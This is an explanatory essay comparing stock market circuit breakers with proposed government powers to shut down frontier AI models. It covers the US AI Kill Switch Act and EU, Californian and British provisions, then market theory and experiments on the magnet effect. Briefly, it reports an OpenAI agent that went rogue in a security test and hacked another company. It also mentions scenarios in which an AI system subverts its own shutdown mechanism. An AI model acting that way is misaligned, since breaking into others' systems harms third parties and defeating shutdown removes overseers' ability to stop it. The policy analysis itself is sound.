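# Whether mandated emergency shutdown of AI systems can backfire as stock market circuit breakers can

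## Market halts, AI shutdown orders and the ways each can backfire

A stock market circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading across the market when an index of share prices moves by a set amount. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988, after the largest one-day fall in modern market history, and most other major markets have since introduced their own versions. Some lawmakers now want a comparable power over artificial intelligence. They propose shutdown orders, which would let a government instruct a company to restrict, suspend or stop a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some evidence from the long record of market halts suggests that a halt people expect can bring on the event it is supposed to stop, which raises the question of whether a shutdown order could backfire in the same way.

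Mandated AI shutdown became a practical question in 2026. On 23 July two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a frontier model after a serious incident. Days earlier, as Rozen reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents went rogue during a security test and set off a hack of another AI company, Hugging Face. The government had also just used an export law to stop two of Anthropic's models, an approach the sponsors called awkward in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.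 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Critics of market halts mainly warn of a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt hurry to trade before it and so push the price toward the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found the effect in a mathematical model and reported trading data that fit it. The worry is about as old as the rule. Gould (1988) warned in testimony that June that narrow limits and frequent shutdowns would be self-defeating. By contrast, the New York Stock Exchange, in a 2021 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, endorsed a study which concluded that the four US halts of March 2020 appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Exchanges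 had helped to write that study, which assessed their own rule.

Stock exchanges still use trading halts. On 6 November 2026 the Korean exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8 percent. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

### How the US circuit breaker works

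The US rule measures the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, gives three thresholds, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent, which the markets convert into index points each day. A real case makes this easier to follow. On Friday 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 3.59 percent to 6,918.45 amid what one bank strategist called "panic selling", as Lichtenberg reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026). That was about half of the fall that stops trading. Friday's close then fixed the levels for Monday:

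| Fall from previous close | Index level on 23 November 2026 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | about 6,434 | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 13% (Level 2) | about 6,019 | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | about 5,535 | trading ends for the day | trading ends for the day |

The Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. After a 7 percent drop halts trading and the market reopens, the index can hover around that level all afternoon, or fall most of the way to 13 percent, without triggering a second halt.

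According to the SEC filing, the index crossed the 7 percent threshold at 12:56:17 p.m. on 18 March 2020. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and the options markets halted about 900,000 contracts. During the pause, Cboe, an exchange operator, still accepted many new orders and cancellations and held the orders in a queue. The reopening auctions began at 1:11:17 p.m. A halted market therefore still partly operates, because traders can place and cancel orders, and they know to the second when the pause will end.

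Even this well-rehearsed routine did not stop all trading immediately. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where futures on the same index trade, halted trading manually about a minute after each of the four circuit breakers tripped in March, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through despite the halts.

### Why exchanges adopted halts after 1987

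On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), set up to explain the crash, traced the first falls to bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers. Those falls triggered mechanical selling by institutions using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices drop. Mutual funds also sold, to pay customers who wanted their money back. Other institutions anticipated these sales and sold first, which lowered prices further and prompted the institutions using portfolio insurance to sell again.

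That last step deserves attention, because the US stock market had no circuit breaker in 1987. Traders rushed for the exit because they expected other traders to rush. A rush before a halt is thus weak evidence, taken alone, that the halt caused it. (Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, adds that later studies have questioned how much portfolio insurance mattered.)

The Task Force recommended five reforms, including circuit breakers and a unified system for clearing, the process that settles trades. As Kodres explains, the hope was that a pause would let people clear their heads and keep prices from overshooting on the way down. Nobody expected it to reverse a falling market. Hui Chen, the finance professor who led the work on the magnet effect, similarly told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators wanted to give traders a chance to catch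 their breath and gather information.

Kodres gives two further reasons for keeping halts even if they fail to calm anyone. A pause may draw in buyers who were not watching. It also gives staff time to process the backlog of trades. A futures clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if one of them cannot pay, can use that time to check its members' credit and call for more cash. Kodres thinks this extra time matters a great deal, since traders who suspect that their orders are going astray have a second reason to panic. This purpose also carries over most easily to AI, where engineers would need time to find out what a misbehaving system had done.

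### Price limits and halts in a single stock

The Task Force used the term "circuit breakers" for both trading halts and price limits. A trading halt temporarily stops trading in one security or a whole market. A price limit keeps the market open but bars trades outside a set price range. Futures exchanges had used price limits long before 1987, partly to cap the cash that traders with losing positions had to pay in each day.

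The SEC approved limits on overnight US share trading in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), and exchanges expect them to apply from 6 December 2026. Between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., trades in most stocks must stay within about 20 percent of the previous day's late prices. When a stock reaches the edge of its band, trading continues inside the band, with no automatic pause, unless the exchange that lists the stock decides to halt it.

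During regular trading hours, US markets combine the two devices for individual stocks. Each stock has a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, 5 percent either way for some stocks and wider for others. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Exchanges proposed this system after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices swung sharply within minutes. Because the rest of the market stays open, this kind of pause is the closest market parallel to an order against a single AI model.

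### What a shutdown order can and cannot reach

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The file does nothing until a computer loads it onto specialised chips and runs a request through it, a step called inference. The chips sit in data centres, where the company typically runs many copies of the model at once. When a model is hosted this way, users never hold the weights. They reach the model over the internet, through an app or through an interface that lets other firms' software send requests automatically.

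An agent is a program layered on top of a model. It gives the model a goal, carries out each step the model proposes, such as running a command or sending a message, and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. The model runs in a data centre, but the steps take effect elsewhere, such as in a customer's files or on a stranger's server.

This arrangement offers several ways to stop or limit a system, and the House of Representatives bill lists most of them. A company would need a shutdown capability, meaning the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. The bill also mentions milder steps, including throttling (slowing or limiting a model's use without stopping it) and moving operations that rely on the model to an earlier version. A company under an order would have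 to preserve the weights, so a shutdown would be a suspension, and the developer could later restart the same model.

A shutdown switch also cannot stop copies of a model that the developer does not control. Some developers publish their weights, and people who have downloaded them can run the model on their own machines. The same is true of anyone who steals a copy. Stopping inference prevents an agent's next step but does not undo its earlier ones. A deleted file stays deleted, and a script that the agent has installed on another computer may keep running without the model.

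### Three possible harms

People, or AI systems, can act early because they expect a halt. In markets this is called the magnet effect, which Chen and colleagues attribute to traders' fear of holding shares they cannot sell. With AI, a customer might rush a large job through without the usual checks, or a thief might copy a model's weights sooner than planned.

A halt can also harm dependent systems, meaning services or processes that stop or degrade when a market or model is unavailable. A similar problem arose in the crash of 1987. Traders normally kept share and futures prices in line by buying in one market and selling in the other, and they relied on an automated order system at the New York Stock Exchange. The Presidential Task Force reported that the system was no longer useful for this after midday on 19 October, and that the two markets became disconnected, each close to free fall.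 A hospital or software firm that routes its work through one model could face similar disruption if that model is shut down and it has no fallback, such as another supplier or a manual process.

A halt can also come at the wrong time. Every halt needs a trigger, the event or measurement that permits or requires it. A trigger can raise a false alarm by firing when no danger warrants a halt, or miss an event by failing to fire during a real danger. Chen told Vereckey that the data from March 2020 showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared its threshold, and that the market would probably have managed without the halts. The exchanges consider the four days of halts that month a success, so people can dispute whether even a precise numerical trigger fired correctly. China's circuit breaker of January 2016, with a first threshold of only 5 percent, went off on two of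 its first four days before the authorities dropped it.

With AI, the more likely error may be acting too late. The House bill's emergency power begins only when the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred. The bill's definition of an incident includes a system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet, but an agent can do a lot while officials consult one another.

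### Where markets and AI differ

A share index is public and moves continuously through the trading day, so any trader can work out how far it is from triggering a halt. Chen and colleagues based their data analysis on that distance. Frontier models have no comparable public measure. Under the House bill, an official would decide when to order a shutdown, and companies' confidential incident reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Many customers might learn of an order only when the service stopped. The developer's own staff would probably see trouble earlier, so fewer people could act early than in a market, and they would be better informed.

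The magnet effect also depends on a feedback loop in which selling lowers the price and the lower price triggers the halt. A customer who rushes a job through a model does not bring a shutdown closer unless that job causes an incident. Rushing to act before an AI shutdown could still do damage, but it looks less likely to reinforce itself.

The length of a shutdown, however, could make it more likely to backfire than a market halt. Most US market halts last minutes and end after a set time, whereas the House bill sets no length for a shutdown. People have more reason to get something done before an interruption starts if it will be long or they don't know when it will end.

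All traders also face the same rule at the same moment. The Task Force wanted coordinated halts because linked markets behave as one, and Kodres notes that traders shut out of one market will move to another. A shutdown order would instead apply to a single company while its competitors kept operating. That helps dependent systems that can switch supplier, but if the order was meant to stop a dangerous use of the model, the user can switch too.

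Finally, an AI agent may be able to react to a halt, which a stock index cannot do. The House bill's loss-of-control scenarios include a system that subverts its own shutdown mechanism. Stock market research offers little insight into that possibility, because traders can rush to trade before a circuit breaker triggers but have no ordinary way to disable it.

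## What laws and bills require of frontier AI developers

Some laws require AI developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models but let the developers decide when to use it. Others let a government order a shutdown. People call both a "kill switch", so they are easy to confuse.

Only the power to order a shutdown resembles a market halt. American exchanges could stop trading long before circuit breakers were introduced in 1988, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914. Circuit breakers added a rule that halts trading under conditions traders can see coming, so they may hurry to trade before it takes effect. A switch that a developer keeps for its own use changes much less for customers, who already know that the company can suspend their accounts or retire a model.

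### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House bill, H.R. 9917, combines the duty and the power. It would apply to a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offers that system to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company's first model would therefore be exempt until the year after it earned that much, however capable it was. These thresholds may change, because the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

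Within the same 90 days, the department would write rules requiring companies to keep the shutdown capability, which ranges from suspending a single account to stopping the whole system. The department would only have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses, such as throttling the model, disabling a capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup. The Secretary of Homeland Security could comply with the bill without requiring any of these responses.

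The department must likewise consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but this duty is in the clause on writing rules. The clause on emergency orders requires only that action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A Secretary would thus have to match the order to the danger from the model, but that clause would not require considering the effect on a power company that relies on the model. Good rules could fix this in advance by ensuring that a backup exists.

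The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to save the model's weights and operating records, confirm that it had carried out the order, and tell users about it "to the extent practicable". Because this notice comes after the order, people running systems that depend on the model are not guaranteed a warning.

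The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company could therefore wait a week for its first answer with the model switched off. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

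A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so defying an order would make little commercial sense. But a developer whose model brought in more than about $7.3 billion a year would lose less by paying the maximum fine than by obeying, although the government could also take it to court.

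Congressman Ted Lieu's office announced the bill as a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the bill would have covered that incident. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the break-in began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that another company's servers are not a controlled environment. That reply is weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

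The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and it lapses if it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027. Lieu would be well placed to reintroduce it, because House Democrats will control the House and have elected him to chair their caucus. On 1 December he said he expected more AI hearings and votes in the new Congress, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). He also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

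### What the European Union can already order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Before using it, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any resulting promises binding. A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

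This is product-safety law, the kind used to take faulty products off the market, and it is poorly suited to emergencies. Article 93 sets no deadlines. A developer could also comply while still running the same model for everyone outside the EU, and it would probably learn of the Commission's concerns well before any order. The Next Web reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, publishes nothing on the subject, so outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used the power.

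Article 14 of the same Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a "safe state", using a stop button or something similar. The Act doesn't define that phrase. For software that controls pumps, it presumably means that the pumps keep running under manual control or stop in an order that doesn't burst a pipe. A safe state matters in any shutdown because a sudden stop can itself cause damage.

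Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed it, according to the law firm Cooley. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the leasing industry's trade body, Leaseurope. Even then, the duty will fall on the provider of the applicant-screening software, a company that may only be a customer of a frontier developer. The software's stop button would halt that product but not the underlying model.

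### California's earlier attempt

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047 two years before Lieu and Moran introduced theirs. Under the bill, a developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a model that cost more than $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

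SB 1047 addressed critical infrastructure more directly than the House bill does. When carrying out a full shutdown, a developer would have had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would also have required each developer to write a safety protocol describing the conditions under which it would shut its model down, and to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed. If the published version had included those conditions, customers could have read in advance what would trigger a shutdown. That would have come close to the public threshold of a circuit breaker, although the developer would have both set and applied the threshold. The state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

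The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in Fortune in August 2024 that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might later switch off. Like traders who rush to sell before a trading halt, these developers would be reacting to a shutdown they expect, but the effect would be slower because they might avoid the programs from the start. The shutdown requirement partly addressed this concern by covering only copies under the original developer's control.

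Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but contains no shutdown requirement.

### The British proposal on data centres

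In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as new clause 12. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors, including Labour and Conservative MPs. The clause would have let the government make regulations under which a minister could shut down an AI system or a whole data centre. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a breach of an important computer network, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk.

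Sobel's clause included practical requirements that the House bill leaves out. Data centre operators would have had to hold regular emergency exercises so that they could receive and carry out an order safely. Before resuming after a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have had seven days to report to Parliament on the order and the reasons for it.

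Its weakness was that it let a minister switch off a data centre, which may house the computers of many customers who have nothing to do with the emergency. Sobel himself, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Yet the clause treated disruption to essential services only as a reason to order a shutdown, and did not require the minister to weigh the disruption that the shutdown would cause.

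The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026 and did not add it to the bill. In September Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords, which he called a "vital safety net", as ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC.

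That reasoning is stronger for Britain than for the United States, because the US government can order an American developer to stop a model for every user in the world, while the British government can often cut off only users in Britain. It isn't conclusive even for Britain, since cutting off British users might still protect a British hospital from a model that is misbehaving inside the hospital's systems.

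A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* would let ministers direct organisations such as providers of essential services to stop using, or to disable, a supplier's product on national security grounds. The wording isn't specific to AI, but it seems broad enough to cover a hosted model. Ministers would have to give the organisation a reasonable period for anything it must do, and consult both the organisation and the supplier where practicable. They could also require everyone involved to keep the direction secret.

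### Which provisions could halt a model against its developer's will

The table sorts the provisions by who has to be able to stop a system and who can order it stopped.

| Provision | Duty to keep a shutdown capability | Power to order a shutdown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large frontier developers | Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee in late November 2026 |
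| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | None | European Commission, for the EU market | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of the costliest models | None without a court | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | None | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New clause 12 (UK) | Data centre operators | Secretary of State | Commons did not add it to the bill |

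Article 93 is the only order power in the table that is in force, and it is probably the least like a circuit breaker. The US government halted two models in June 2026 by using export controls rather than any of these provisions. Only the House bill contains a numerical threshold, for unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Outsiders could follow those figures, but the Secretary could also issue an order after other kinds of incident that have no numerical threshold, and would not have to issue one when the threshold was reached. If people rush before an AI shutdown, they will therefore mostly be acting on rumours, news or inside knowledge of an incident.

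Requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability creates a different danger, that the wrong person may use it. In the Commons debate of 16 June, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, according to Hansard. Whoever held those switches could have disabled public transport. An attacker who gained control of a frontier developer's switch could similarly cut off all the developer's customers at once, and a more thorough switch would cause a worse outage.

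### The dispute over shutdown powers

One supporter, Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." In the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, he predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster, enter higher-stakes markets and win customers from competitors who can't.

This seems plausible. A bank would prefer an agent it knows someone can stop. But if a reliable way to stop an agent wins customers, developers have a commercial reason to build one without a law. OpenAI told two House Democrats in September that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, The Next Web reported. For now, its staff pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. A legal duty would mainly matter for a developer that cut corners, or whose switch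 had never worked properly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, makes roughly this point, complaining that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down.

Beall's argument gives much less support to the power to issue shutdown orders, which lets someone other than the driver apply the brakes. A company deciding whether to build on a model would have to consider that the government, as well as the developer, could decide to shut it down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the bill raises continuity concerns for business customers. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters backed a shutdown requirement. By their description, the question was about a guaranteed capability, so the result is weak evidence of support for federal orders.

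The better argument for government shutdown orders is that a developer may be the wrong party to decide when to turn off its model. It loses money for every hour the model is off, and it may be slow to believe that its product has gone wrong. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues that the government must be able to shut systems down when they threaten national security. That argument doesn't depend on whether developers release models faster.

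The argument against orders begins with the power the House bill gives one official. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions that decide which companies are covered, determine that an incident had happened, issue the order and then rule on the company's first appeal. An incident need not involve any harm, and much of the evidence would stay out of public view. A government could pressure a company it disliked by threatening an order without issuing one. The bill's checks are consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and review in court, but the report and the review come only after the model has stopped.

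In October the British government proposed a clause that would give it "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies are based, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked ministers how they would keep a foreign state's decision from derailing Britain's digital plans. Her example, recorded in Hansard, was that Washington had just withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Under the House bill, a foreign hospital that lost its model could not appeal, since only the company can petition.

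Market circuit breakers largely avoid the objection about unchecked power. Once the rule is in place, no official chooses when to halt trading, so nobody can use the halt to punish one trader or spare another. But a fixed public threshold also lets traders see the halt coming. If Congress limited the Secretary's power by allowing shutdown orders only when a published measurement crossed a set level, it would also give people a reason to rush to act before the measurement reached that level.

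## Theory and laboratory experiments on acting before a halt

A trader who sees a halt coming can trade now, usually on worse terms, or wait and risk finding the market shut. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1990s and have tested it in experiments where students trade for real money. Two of the main models give reasons to expect a rush to trade before a halt, and a third gives a reason to expect the halt to help. All three could apply to the same halt.

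### Trading early to avoid a lock-out

The best-known early model is in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994). Its traders have to buy or sell a certain amount for reasons outside the model, such as a need for cash. They prefer to spread the trade over time, because a large order moves the price against whoever places it. Suppose that every 1,000 shares sold in one batch lower the price by $1, and that the price recovers before the next batch. A trader who sells 10,000 shares at once loses $10 on each share, or $100,000. A trader who sells them in two batches of 5,000 loses $5 on each share, or $50,000.

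A circuit breaker puts the later batch at risk, because the market may close before the trader can sell it. A trader who badly needs to sell therefore moves some shares into the earlier batch and accepts a worse price for them. The model's result is that prices swing more and a halt becomes more likely, because the larger earlier batch pushes the price further. Chen and colleagues, discussing this model in a 2017 draft of their paper, add that the trades move to a time when fewer people are ready to take the other side.

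Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers two linked markets, one busier than the other. Some traders move from the busier market to the quieter one, so price swings shrink in the busier market and grow in the quieter one.

A trader big enough to set off the halt alone may instead hold back. Subrahmanyam's 2012 review for the British government, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* (the same title as the investors' guide), describes an investor with valuable private information who would like to place one large order but makes it smaller if the full order might stop the market. A rush is therefore more likely to come from a crowd, in which each person can ignore their own small effect on the trigger.

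### Giving up borrowed positions before a halt

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* models two groups of investors who see the same news and disagree only about how fast the payout on shares will grow. No investor panics, is forced to sell or has private information. One group judges the growth rate correctly. The other becomes more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news, so it is usually the more pessimistic group once the price has fallen a long way.

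Investors in both groups have logarithmic utility, so losing a given percentage of their wealth hurts equally however rich they are, and losing everything is infinitely bad. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to hold extra shares. If the price falls by a set fraction from its opening level, the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

Without a circuit breaker, the price S lies between the two groups' valuations, weighted by their shares of total wealth:

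1/S = (optimists' share ÷ optimists' valuation) + (pessimists' share ÷ pessimists' valuation)

Suppose the optimists value a share at 100 and own 80 percent of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at 90. The price is then about 98.

Now suppose the market is about to close. An optimist who has borrowed to buy shares won't be able to sell any if bad news arrives during the closure, and could lose everything. Investors with logarithmic utility won't take any chance of that, so the optimists repay all their loans. With nobody borrowing, the pessimists can't lend and must put all their wealth into shares. They will do that only at their own valuation, so the price falls by 8 percent, to 90, without any news about the companies.

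That closing price is the same however little the pessimists own, a result Chen and colleagues call surprising. The price therefore has further to fall when almost everyone in the market is optimistic. If pessimists had only 5 percent of the wealth, the price would be about 99.4 without a circuit breaker, but it would still have to fall to 90 at a halt.

The optimists also start borrowing less before the price reaches the threshold, and they cut their borrowing further as it gets closer. This lowers the price and makes it swing more. In this model, the magnet effect is the difference a circuit breaker makes to the probability of reaching the threshold within a given time. The effect is close to zero when the price is far from the threshold. It generally grows as the price falls, then disappears when the price is almost certain to reach the threshold with or without a circuit breaker. Regulators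 who choose a threshold using data from a market without a circuit breaker will therefore underestimate how often it will trigger.

A tight threshold makes very large daily price ranges rarer, but only because trading stops. It also makes moderate ranges more common and raises volatility within the day.

Two features of the model limit what regulators can learn from it. After a halt, its market stays shut for the rest of the day, whereas most US halts last 15 minutes. The extra volatility is greater early in the session, when a closure would last longer, so a short halt should presumably have a weaker effect. The 2017 version also begins with a market without flaws, so a halt has nothing to fix. Chen and colleagues offer it as a benchmark to which others can add flaws. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that a circuit breaker may lower or raise investors' overall welfare, and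 Chen told Vereckey that a full policy analysis would need quite a bit more work.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (2019) also derives a magnet effect from investors' anticipation of a halt. It finds that the effect is weaker, but still present, when volatility triggers the halt instead of the price level.

### How a halt can bring buyers back

Both of these models concern people who want to sell. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, studied the potential buyers. A buyer can place a market order, which trades at whatever price is available, or a limit order, which trades only at a stated price or better. Neither lets the buyer use all the relevant information. For example, a buyer might want a share at 80 if the price is low because too many people are selling at once, but not if the company has had bad news, and the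 buyer cannot make either order depend on the reason.

In normal trading, uncertainty about the price at which a market order will execute hardly matters. But when a huge volume of selling arrives, an order sent when the price is 80 might execute at 85 or at 70. Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk. It makes buyers hold back when sellers most need them, so the price falls further than the news justifies.

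A halt can help by letting orders build up, showing everyone how far sellers outnumber buyers, and reopening at a single price. Lucy Ackert, an economist who has run several experiments on halts, quotes the pair's view in the Government Office for Science's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* (2012) that a halt should reduce transactional risk to "stimulate value-buyer responsiveness". Ackert notes that they modelled a single stock, so applying the argument to a whole market takes a further step.

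Subrahmanyam was unconvinced by arguments of this kind. In his 2012 review, he called it "highly presumptuous" to assume that traders need a pause because they don't know what they are doing. That objection works better against the idea that halts calm people down than against Greenwald and Stein's model, in which buyers are calm but can't reliably predict the price they will pay.

Their argument depends on what happens during the halt. Buyers learn something if the exchange accepts orders, publishes the imbalance and reopens with an auction, but they may learn nothing if it only stops trading. That is probably why the two authors limit their claim to halts that are "properly designed and implemented".

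The prospect of a halt can make traders sell sooner while the index is still falling, but the halt itself can attract buyers a few minutes later. Whether halts do more good than harm depends on the size of each effect, which theory alone can't determine.

### An example with ten holders

A simple example shows how one sale before a possible halt can prompt another. Ten people each hold one share. Some can part with theirs more easily than others, so selling now costs the first holder 0.5, the second 1.0, and so on up to 5.0 for the tenth. Anyone still holding a share when trading halts loses 10. Each sale lowers the price and raises the chance of a halt by 5 percentage points.

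A holder sells if the chance of a halt multiplied by 10 exceeds the cost of selling. If the chance starts at 4 percent, waiting costs the first holder 0.4 on average and selling costs 0.5, so the first holder waits, and everyone else does too.

If the chance of a halt starts at 6 percent, waiting costs the first holder 0.6, against 0.5 for selling, so the first holder sells. That raises the chance to 11 percent, so waiting costs the second holder 1.1, against 1.0 for selling. The second holder sells too, which raises the chance to 16 percent, and the third holder faces a cost of 1.6 for waiting and 1.5 for selling. Waiting costs 0.1 more than selling at every step, so all ten holders sell and the chance of a halt reaches 56 percent.

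By selling, the holders lose 27.5 for certain. If they had all waited at 6 percent, their combined losses would have averaged 6. Yet each made a sensible choice given what the others were doing.

The result also holds if the holders are not short-sighted and each tries to predict what the others will do. Suppose the chance starts at 4 percent. In any group that might sell, the member with the highest selling cost does better by waiting, even if the rest sell. That member drops out, then the next, until nobody is left to sell. If the chance starts at 6 percent, the first holder sells whatever the others do, and the rest follow.

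Small changes to the numbers can prevent the rush:

| Starting chance of a halt | Loss if caught | Added by each sale | Holders who sell | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 5 points | 0 | 4% |
| 6% | 10 | 5 points | 10 | 56% |
| 6% | 8 | 5 points | 0 | 6% |
| 6% | 10 | 3 points | 1 | 9% |
| 6% | 10 | nothing | 1 | 6% |

The example leaves out buyers. In a real market a lower price attracts some of them, which slows the fall, so each sale might add less than 5 points. If a halt also brings in buyers, as Greenwald and Stein argue it can, and the market reopens at a better price, a holder caught by the halt loses less. In the example, cutting that loss from 10 to 8 is enough to prevent the rush.

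### Four conditions for a magnet effect

A magnet effect needs four things, and the example shows what happens when each is missing.

1. People foresee the halt. If the chance rises from 4 to 6 percent and nobody notices, nobody sells. Subrahmanyam's 2012 review gives this as one reason to prefer rare halts at officials' discretion, since traders find it harder to race against a halt they cannot predict.
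2. The halt is costly for those it catches. At a loss of 8 or less, the first holder has no reason to sell.
3. People can still act before it. A holder who can't find a buyer, or whose order won't go through in time, has to wait whatever the risk.
4. Acting early brings the halt closer. If sales add nothing to the chance of a halt, the first holder still sells, but the others don't follow.

The first three conditions are enough to make some people act early, which can itself do harm. Adding the fourth produces a magnet effect, in which early action makes a halt more likely. Researchers need to distinguish the two because an experiment may show that people act early without showing a magnet effect.

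### Laboratory markets with and without halts

Market records can't show what would have happened on the same day without a halt, but researchers can run similar markets in a laboratory under different rules. For *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999; journal version 2001) recruited 72 traders, nearly all of them master's students at Georgia Tech who had taken or were taking a finance course. The traders earned an average of about $30 for a two-hour session.

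The researchers ran nine markets with eight traders in each. Participants traded certificates that paid uncertain dividends. Each market had six rounds, and each round began with a new set of certificates and had three periods of up to three minutes. In the middle period, two traders received private information about future dividends.

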